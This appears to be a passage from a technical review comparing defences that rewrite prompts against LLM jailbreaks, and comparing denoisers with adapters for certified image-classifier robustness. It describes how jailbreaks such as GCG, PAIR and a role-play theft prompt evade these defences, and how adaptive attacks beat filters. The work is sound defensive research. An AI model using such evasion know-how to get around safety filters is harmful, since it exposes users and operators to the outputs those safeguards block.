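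A paraphrase can change nearly every word of a text while keeping its meaning, which is more than any of these certificates cover. An attacker with a language model can produce as many paraphrases as needed. Some defences also paraphrase each prompt before passing it to a chat model, but they do not guarantee robustness to any set number of changed words.

Even a certificate that covers only a few changed words can include changes that reverse a text's meaning. If a classifier labels "a worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive with a one-word certificate, it must also label "a worthless way to spend two hours" as positive. A larger certificate may therefore force a sentiment classifier to make more mistakes. Small image perturbations don't normally change what a picture shows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and consider fake-news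 detection less exposed because it relies on features spread across the whole text.

Restoring words can introduce the same kind of error without an attacker. If the mask hides "not" in "the film is not good", a language model might replace it with "very". The classifier then correctly labels the restored sentence as positive, but the original review was negative. When this happens in most copies, the wrong label wins the vote and may even receive a certificate. Hiding more words allows larger certificates but makes such mistakes more common.

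## Rewriting prompts before a chat model reads them

Although a chat model writes free text, its choice between answering a request and refusing it resembles classification. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks can still get them to answer. A front end can rewrite each prompt before the frozen model reads it, in the hope of removing whatever prevents a refusal while keeping the request.

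Attackers have far more freedom with prompts than with images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody inspects the prompts sent to a chat model, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. They propose limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the changes. Their main test used GCG, which adds a string of mostly nonsensical text to a harmful request. Finding such strings took 513,000 model evaluations.

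### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each incoming prompt, then gave the frozen chat model the paraphrase instead of the original. This takes one extra model call and no training. A paraphraser should preserve an ordinary instruction but change a nonsense string enough to stop it from working. The table shows how often each chat model answered harmful requests.

| Chat model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | No attack |
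|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removes nearly all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It does little for Alpaca, which never learned to refuse harmful requests and answers almost all of them even without an attack. Alpaca's small improvement comes from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

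Paraphrasing prompts with GPT-3.5 lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The test capped paraphrases at 100 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to preserve a long document pasted into a prompt.

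Jain and colleagues suggest combining paraphrasing with a detector. A filter that flags improbable text caught all the GCG prompts but also about 9% of ordinary ones. Refusing that many ordinary prompts would be unacceptable, but a system could paraphrase only the flagged prompts. If the ordinary prompts it flags are typical, the overall loss from paraphrasing would drop from about 10% to about 1%.

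### Random character changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence needs no rewriting model and no training:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the frozen chat model.
3. Check whether each reply complies with a harmful request, using a list of refusal phrases or another model as the judge.
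4. If more than half comply, return one of those replies. Otherwise return one of the others.

SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2, when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced enough characters. With two copies, which require one extra call, and 10% of the characters changed, the rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, whose jailbreaks are readable text. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

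The vote helps only if the changes disable the attack in most copies. If they have a 70% chance of disabling it in each copy, a vote over ten copies, with ties counting as refusals, blocks the attack about 95% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote blocks it 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

Robey and colleagues use this kind of calculation to give a guarantee, but they must assume that a jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of its added string change. Their guarantee therefore covers only attacks that are fragile in this way, whereas the certificates for images and masked words cover every attack within a stated size. Taken literally, the assumption is false if two strings of the same length both work for one request and differ in at least k characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM.

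Random typing errors also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. Changing more characters can raise the measured attack success rate, because the chat model may reply that the question is unreadable, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases counts this reply as a successful jailbreak.

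To protect ordinary use, Robey and colleagues also tried returning the reply to the original prompt after the vote. They report that this removed the loss on an instruction-following benchmark. However, the rule as printed returns the original reply when the vote finds no jailbreak, which would release the harmful answer if the copies of an attacked prompt were refused. The rule makes sense only if reversed, so that it returns the original reply when every copy receives an answer.

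### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Robey and colleagues suggested using paraphrases or other changes that preserve meaning instead of random character changes. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) do this with SemanticSmooth, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They prompt the chat model itself to rewrite each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. The chat model answers every rewritten copy, GPT-3.5 judges the replies, and the majority decides. Each copy needs one call to rewrite it, one to answer it and one to judge the reply, so ten copies would take 30 calls instead of one.

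The only trained part is a small selector that chooses the rewrites for each prompt. Ji and colleagues built it by adding one layer to a pretrained sentence encoder. They trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 ordinary instructions, rewarding refusals of the jailbreaks and correct answers to the ordinary instructions. The selector learned to summarise or reformat jailbreaks and to make only light corrections to ordinary prompts.

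The next table gives results for Vicuna-13B on 50 harmful requests. The first two columns use jailbreaks prepared for the undefended model. In the third, PAIR could query the defended model. The last two columns measure ordinary performance, and higher is better.

| Front end | GCG | PAIR | PAIR on defended model | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
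| Paraphrasing by a second model | 20% | 36% | 70% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| SemanticSmooth with selector | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth lowers ordinary performance by only two or three points, because the selector leaves most harmless prompts almost unchanged. The drop was similar on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate fell from 92% to 28%. On Llama 2, PAIR's success rate fell from 86% to 24%, but the share of instructions followed also fell, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

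These comparisons favour the selector, which was trained on the same kinds of jailbreaks and instructions that they use. Its training set did not include AutoDAN, an attack that refines handwritten jailbreaks. Against SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded 26% of the time with prompts prepared for the undefended model and 42% with prompts prepared for the defended one.

### Guessing the request from the answer

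Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, rewrite the prompt without using its wording at all:

1. The chat model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second language model receives only the answer and guesses what request produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several.
3. The chat model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user receives the first answer unchanged.

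The attacker writes the prompt but can influence the answer only indirectly, so the guessed request is harder to manipulate. Back-translation needs two extra model calls and no training. The last call can stop after about 20 tokens, once it is clear whether the model is refusing. With this shortcut, an ordinary prompt on Vicuna took 50 seconds on average, compared with 42 without a defence and 128 with SmoothLLM.

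Ordinary users lose out only when a bad guess leads to an unnecessary refusal. On the open models, Wang and colleagues therefore ignore a guess if the chat model would have been unlikely to give the original answer to it. GPT-4 rated the quality of the final replies from 1 to 10:

| Chat model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 7.35 | 8.43 | 8.60 |
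| Llama-2-13B | 7.36 | 5.81 | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.80 | 5.89 | 6.69 | 6.34 |

Back-translation reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 2%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 8% and paraphrasing to 16%. The test counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so these figures understate the danger.

### Harmful requests in ordinary language

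Almost any rewriting damages a GCG string, because the string depends on its exact characters, but a good paraphrase preserves the meaning that a jailbreak in ordinary language depends on. Wang and colleagues give an example of a prompt that presents a theft as a role-playing exercise. The paraphraser reworded the prompt but kept the scenario, and GPT-3.5 answered it. SmoothLLM's character changes didn't help either. Back-translation reduced the prompt to a plain request to steal, which GPT-3.5 refused.

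Paraphrasing a prompt can translate an attack into ordinary language instead of removing it, because even a nonsense string may carry some meaning for the model. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. The paraphrase dropped the added string in 17 cases, but in the other 83 it turned the string into a readable instruction, such as a request for a particular tone or format. When human evaluators saw the chat model's reply to one of two GCG prompts, they picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

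Stronger rewriting can remove a misleading scenario, but it also loses details that honest users need. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film review in English with no capital letters. The summary of this request keeps the rule about capitals but drops the one about English.

### Attacks aimed at the rewriting

Wang and colleagues ran PAIR first as an oblivious attack on the chat model alone, then against the model and front end together. The table lists the attack success rates on 50 harmful requests.

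| Chat model | PAIR aimed at | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model alone | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole system | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | Model alone | 36% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Whole system | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | Model alone | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | Whole system | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

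SmoothLLM and paraphrasing do not protect Vicuna once PAIR can query the model and defence together. Where PAIR succeeds more often than it does against the undefended model, the difference could be chance, since each request counts for two percentage points. Random rewriting may also give an attacker who makes many attempts more chances to succeed by luck, as it does with randomised image purifiers. Back-translation helps on all three models, but PAIR still succeeds on 44% of requests to Vicuna.

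Robey and colleagues found that a version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM was no stronger than the ordinary one. But they computed the adapted attack on a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM, so its failure to do better may reflect a poor stand-in or the limits of GCG. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to a paraphraser's weights can make it reproduce an adversarial string exactly, though they expect this to be much harder when the weights are secret. Wang and colleagues didn't test back-translation against an attacker with full access, and they acknowledge that it may miss harmful requests hidden in a cipher.

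A stock attack such as PAIR may also be too weak a test, even when it queries the whole system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and adapted attacks for each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human participants in a competition succeeded in every scenario tested. None of the 12 defences rewrites prompts, so this is only indirect evidence about paraphrasing or back-translation. Still, the published results for rewriting rely on the fixed jailbreaks and stock attacks that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

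### Filters and deployed systems

A trained input filter labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and passes accepted prompts on unchanged, so it avoids the loss of detail that comes with rewriting, although it may block harmless prompts. Nasr and colleagues describe these filters as a common defence and tested four, including Google's commercial Model Armor. Their automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

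*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes another approach, in which Google trained Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks. According to the paper, the public version of Gemini 2.0 has guardrails between the user and the model's raw output, which the paper's attack tests left out.

Both papers show companies investing in defences other than rewriting, but neither compares those defences with rewriting or says that a company abandoned it, so they don't establish whether trained filters have replaced prompt rewriting in deployed chat systems. Filters are probably easier to add to a busy service, since a small classifier needs less computation than generating a new prompt or several complete replies. However, Nasr and colleagues' results give no reason to think filters are harder to defeat.

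## Denoisers compared with adapters inside the model

Denoising an image and paraphrasing a prompt change only the model's input. A defender who has the model's weights can instead keep them frozen and insert an adapter, a small trainable module that changes the features the model computes. On ImageNet, adapters trained on noisy images certify about as many images as the best diffusion pipelines and take much less time to run. Their reported results on CIFAR-10 are far higher, but there are good reasons to doubt them.

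### Changing the picture or the features

The layers of a network multiply their input h by matrices of weights. A low-rank adapter leaves such a matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction to its output:

$$W_0 h + BAh$$

The matrix A reduces h to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full size. The adapter's rank is the count of those few numbers. In ViT-B, an image transformer with 87 million weights, a typical W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights. A rank-4 adapter for it has 6,144 weights.

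An adapter can sometimes do the same thing as a denoiser. In the two-pixel example, the denoiser changed the classifier's score from 3x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂. An adapter that subtracts 2 from both weights produces the same score, and therefore the same votes and certified radius. In a deep network the two are no longer interchangeable, because a denoiser has to turn the noisy copy into a complete picture before the classifier runs, while an adapter can correct the features at many layers. The adapter's low rank, however, limits each correction to a few directions.

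A denoiser computes its output from the noisy copy of a photograph, so the output can't contain more information about the subject than the copy did, and blur may hide some of it. A diffusion model does add general knowledge of what photographs look like, whereas an adapter has to rely on the knowledge already in the classifier. Adapters should therefore work best with large pretrained classifiers.

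Randomized smoothing certifies either design in the same way, since its theorem holds for any classifier.

### Running time, storage and access

The table compares a pretrained diffusion model with a rank-4 adapter for ViT-L, a transformer with about 304 million weights.

| | Diffusion denoiser | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The classifier's labels | The classifier's weights |
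| Training | None | On labelled pictures with noise added |
| Extra weights on ImageNet | 552 million | About 0.4 million |
| Extra work per noisy copy | One pass through the diffusion model | None |
| A new noise level | Same denoiser | New adapter |
| A new classifier | Same denoiser | New adapter |

The extra computation matters most, because each certificate needs many noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model and transformer together process 825 images per second on an A100 GPU. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes about two weeks.

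The reported latency on ImageNet is 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take over four hours. It is more plausible that 1.5 seconds is the time for the whole batch, in which case 10,000 copies would take about eight minutes, close to DiffSmooth's 564 seconds with ResNet-50.

A low-rank adapter adds no running time, because the defender can compute W₀ + BA once and use the result in place of W₀. The defender still has to classify every noisy copy, but without the diffusion model the DiffSmooth test would have taken seconds instead of minutes. The saving is smaller with a large transformer, which takes longer to run than ResNet-50. Some other adapters slow the classifier down. Prompt tuning, for example, adds trainable vectors to the input of each layer, and *Certified PEFTSmoothing* uses 100 of them, on top of the 197 that ViT-B computes from the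 picture.

The same paper reports that its method has 1,000 times fewer trained weights than diffusion denoisers and 10 times fewer than DnCNN, the denoiser in Salman and colleagues' main experiments. Its own figures give ratios of about 650 and 7, since the low-rank adapter has 81,000 trained weights, the diffusion model 52.5 million and DnCNN 558,000. The paper's prompts and larger adapters have more trained weights than DnCNN. A defender who downloads a pretrained diffusion model trains none of its weights, so the comparison also overstates what the adapter saves.

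Adapters need little storage even when there are many classifiers. A provider with 20 classifiers the size of ViT-L and three noise levels would need 60 adapters, which together have about 24 million weights, far fewer than one diffusion model. Training and validating all 60 would be a larger burden than storing them.

### Adapters that only work with noise

An adapter trained at one noise level can fail badly at another. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, trained a ViT-B adapter on ImageNet pictures with noise of σ = 0.25. It labelled 75.8% of test pictures correctly at that level, 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and 0.2% at σ = 1.

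The paper proposes an ensemble of three adapters for when the noise level is unknown. The ensemble scores 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the three levels, each two to four percentage points below the adapter trained for that level. In randomized smoothing, though, the defender always knows the noise level and can load the matching adapter, since all three are small enough to store.

The mismatch can extend to pictures without noise. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* lists a certified accuracy of 61.1% for its low-rank adapter on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, but a clean accuracy of 3.9%. The 3.9% probably describes the adapted network on pictures with no noise added, because the vote can't certify more pictures than it labels correctly. A defender who also wants fast, ordinary predictions would then have to switch the adapter off and use the original weights, which is equivalent to bypassing a denoiser.

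### A query-trained version with a doubtful certificate

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* also proposes a method for classifiers whose weights are inaccessible. It queries the classifier to train a small network that computes a pattern from each image and adds it to the pixels. This network is a front end rather than an adapter, despite the paper's title. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the method reaches 83% accuracy, compared with 60% for DnCNN, and roughly matches the diffusion denoiser.

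The published formula adds the noise η last:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon\,h(x)\big) + \eta$$

Here ε sets the strength of the pattern, and clipping keeps the pixel values in range. Denoised smoothing adds the noise first, so the vote includes everything the defence computes. This formula adds the pattern before the vote, so the certificate covers only changes made to the picture after the pattern is added. An attacker who changes the original picture also changes the pattern, and the combined change may be larger than the attack alone. Without a limit on how much h(x) can change, the stated radius doesn't protect the original picture.

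### Results on ImageNet

Deng and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters and the final classification layer for ViT-B and ViT-L on images with added Gaussian noise, using the true labels. To certify an image, they classified 10,000 noisy copies without a denoiser and counted the votes for each label.

The table also includes a network from *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) that was trained entirely for noise. They regard a separate denoiser as sufficient but perhaps unnecessary, since the classifier needs features that resist noise rather than a clean picture. Their transformer first learns to reconstruct photographs from copies with noise on every pixel and three quarters of the patches missing. They then discard the decoder, which produces the reconstruction, and train the encoder, which computes the features, to classify noisy photographs.

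| Pipeline | Weights in use | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen BEiT large | 857M | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained BEiT large | 857M | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, ViT-B | 87M | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, ViT-L | 304M | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
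| Rank-4 adapter, ViT-B | 87M | 71.8% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Rank-4 adapter, ViT-L | 305M | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% |

The ViT-L adapter beats the frozen diffusion pipeline at every radius, by 4 to 16 points. Deng and colleagues tested 500 pictures, which gives each of their figures a standard error of about two points:

$$\sqrt{0.754 \times 0.246 / 500} \approx 0.019$$

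The four-point lead at radius 0.5 could therefore be chance, but the leads at the other radii are too large to be. DiffSmooth is ahead of the adapter at radii 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0 and behind it at 1.0 and 1.5. All five gaps are under two points, so the two methods perform effectively the same. The masked autoencoder has the highest figures at radii 2.0 and 3.0.

These rows don't isolate the effect of the adapter, because the classifiers differ in their pretraining. The ViT-L adapter also beats the BEiT large model that was trained on noise and used without a denoiser, by 5 points at radius 0.5 and 13 at radius 1, with only about 0.1% as many trained weights. Training so few weights is unlikely to work better than training all of them, so part of the lead probably comes from the classifier or the training recipe.

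On ViT-B, rank-3 and rank-4 adapters clearly outperformed rank-5 adapters. A rank-5 adapter can represent anything a rank-4 adapter can, so the drop must come from training, not a lack of capacity. This suggests that differences of a few points between adapters may depend on how well a particular training run went.

The ImageNet results in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* are similar to Deng and colleagues' but slightly lower. Its rank-2 adapter for ViT-B scores 61.1% at σ = 0.5 and 39.0% at σ = 1, while their ViT-B adapters label 65.5% and 46.0% of noisy pictures correctly at those levels. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* compares its figures with the diffusion pipeline's 71.1% and 54.3%, which are certified accuracies at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, not accuracies at those noise levels. If the paper's figures don't require a minimum radius, the matching diffusion figures are 77.1% and 60.0%, and the adapter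 trails by 16 and 21 points instead of 10 and 15. Some of that gap is due to the pipeline's classifier, BEiT large, which is three and a half times the size of ViT-B.

The paper also includes one comparison with the classifier held fixed. Prompt tuning gave higher accuracy on noisy images than a DnCNN denoiser at every noise level tested, with both ViT-B and ViT-L. DnCNN is much weaker than a diffusion model, so this result favours adapters only over the older kind of denoiser.

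Wu and colleagues' ViT-B, a single network with no diffusion model, has a tenth as many weights as the frozen diffusion pipeline and certifies more pictures at every radius except 0.5. But the training is heavy. They pretrained ViT-L with 1,600 passes over the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it with another 50, for a total of about two billion image presentations. The defender also ends up with a new classifier instead of a protected version of an existing one.

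### The CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues report that ViT-B with an adapter certifies 92.8% of images at radius 1. The diffusion pipeline certifies 32.1% with a transformer of the same design, and Wu and colleagues' best version, which was trained for noise throughout, certifies 37.7%.

At σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value equals the full range from black to white. The adapted ViT-B is supposed to label 96.8% of these noisy images correctly. The transformer that Carlini and colleagues used labels 50.8% correctly, even after a diffusion model has denoised the images.

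Resizing could explain the difference. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and ViT-B normally takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so each original pixel becomes a block of 7 by 7. If the software adds noise before enlarging the picture, all 49 pixels in a block share roughly the same noise, but if it adds noise afterwards, each pixel gets independent noise. The network can then average over the block, which reduces the noise by a factor of √49, or seven, so noise of σ = 1 on the enlarged picture does no more harm than noise of σ = 0.14 on the original.

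The radius changes by the same factor. An attack of length r on the original picture affects 49 times as many pixels after enlargement, so its length becomes about 7r. A certified radius of 1 on the enlarged picture would therefore protect the original only against attacks shorter than about 0.14. At that radius, 92.8% would be good but not extraordinary, since Carlini and colleagues' tuned transformer labels 91.2% of pictures correctly at radius 0 and certifies 79.3% at radius 0.25.

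Deng and colleagues don't state when they added the noise, so this remains a suspicion. Their ImageNet results support it, because ImageNet pictures don't need this enlargement and accuracy on noisy ones at σ = 1 is 46.0%, about 50 points lower than on CIFAR-10. At that noise level, the diffusion pipelines do better on ImageNet, where their votes are right on 60.0% of pictures, than on CIFAR-10, where they are right on 49.5%, probably because a small picture has fewer neighbouring pixels to average over. CIFAR-10 has far fewer categories, which should help both methods.

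*Certified PEFTSmoothing* reports equally high CIFAR-10 figures for the same transformer design, including 94.6% at σ = 1. This is a separate result from another group, not a replication, and it may have the same problem.

Deng and colleagues also adapted versions of ResNet-110 that had already been trained on noise. This network is designed for pictures 32 pixels wide, so enlargement doesn't obviously explain the results. The best adapted version certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 1 and 43.9% at radius 2.25, compared with 41.2% and 19.0% for DiffSmooth. The adapter consists of all the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, which has several times as many weights as ResNet-110. It takes the noisy picture as input, so it could do much of the classifying itself. Even so, a noise-trained ResNet-18 would not normally be expected to do so well. No independent group appears to have replicated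 the result.

### Purifiers against adversarially trained CLIP

For defences without a certificate, the equivalent comparison is between a purifier and an adapter trained on attacked pictures. CLIP would be a natural model to use, because researchers have built both purifiers for CLIP and adversarially trained versions of it. But there appears to be no published test that compares a purifier with adversarially trained adapters or prompts on the same CLIP model under the same adaptive attack.

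*CLIPure* has the nearest comparison. It tests a purifier that cleans CLIP's embedding of a picture against FARE and TeCoA, which adversarially train CLIP itself instead of a small adapter. In the original results on ImageNet at 4/255, the version of the purifier based on cosine similarity kept 72.6% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for TeCoA and 33.3% for FARE.

A later appendix to the paper withdraws the claims of white-box robustness. The purifier computes a gradient at each of its own steps, so an attacker has to differentiate through those gradients. The evaluation code omitted the setting that allows this, so the attack ran on incomplete gradients. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, cut the cosine version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.3% at 8/255. BPDA cut the diffusion-based version's accuracy to 0.1%.

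The appendix also explains how the cosine version kept its clean accuracy. The purifier's steps were so large that they swung the embedding back and forth, and after an even number of steps the embedding ended up close to where it started.

Under Square Attack, the diffusion version still averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets, while FARE and TeCoA both scored below 4%. This comparison isn't reliable either. In that test, FARE and TeCoA label 95.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, almost the same as ordinary CLIP's 95.7%, but another table in the paper lists them at 77.7% and 79.6%. Their scores under attack also nearly match ordinary CLIP's, so the test may have loaded CLIP's original weights by mistake. The diffusion version's random noise may also make a query attack less effective without removing the weakness that BPDA exposed.

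Evidence from ordinary classifiers favours adversarial training, which clearly outperformed diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. But adversarial training updated all of the classifiers' weights. A small adapter may lose part of this advantage because robustness requires a larger network, as Mądry and colleagues found.

The difference in running time is much clearer. *CLIPure* reports that DiffPure takes 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics processor, while CLIP takes 0.00036 seconds, about 6,000 times less. Merging a low-rank adapter into CLIP's weights would not add to that time.

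### Using a denoiser and an adapter together

Deng and colleagues suggest combining diffusion models with adapters. Jang and colleagues' pipeline, published the same year, does this with a CLIP-based ViT-B. Comparing this pipeline with Deng and colleagues' adapter for a transformer of the same size gives a rough idea of what the denoiser adds.

| ImageNet, ViT-B | Weights in use | Radius 0.5 | 2.0 |
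|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on noisy pictures | 87M | 71.8% | 34.2% |
| Denoiser, adapter trained on denoised pictures | 639M | 71.9% | 39.4% |

The denoiser makes no difference at radius 0.5. At radius 2, the combined pipeline is five points ahead, a little over twice the standard error of the adapter's figure. The gain may not all come from the denoiser, because the transformers had different pretraining and Jang and colleagues also attacked some of the denoised pictures during training. To use the combined pipeline, the defender must run a 552-million-weight diffusion model on every noisy copy and have access to the classifier's weights.

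DiffSmooth could be a better way to combine denoisers and adapters. It needs a classifier that can handle noisy images, and Deng and colleagues' adapters provide that ability. An adapter could replace the 30 passes of full fine-tuning used on BEiT for DiffSmooth, leaving the original weights unchanged. The combination might also do better than either method alone, since the two perform equally well on ImageNet when used separately.

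### Which constraints favour which

Customers who can reach the classifier only through an API must use a denoiser, and so must anyone without labelled images to train on. A denoiser also suits a provider whose classifiers change often, because it can go in front of a new version without retraining.

An adapter is the better choice for an organisation that has the classifier's weights, keeps the same classifier for a long time and certifies many pictures. The case is stronger if the organisation already plans to tune a pretrained model on its own data, because *Certified PEFTSmoothing* found that tuning for the new dataset and for noise in one round worked about as well as using two separate rounds.

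Judging by the ImageNet figures, a defender with access to the weights has little reason to run a diffusion model against attacks of radius 0.5. At a radius of 2 or more, a defender with enough computing power has good reason to consider either a denoiser combined with an adapter or a network trained for noise from the start.
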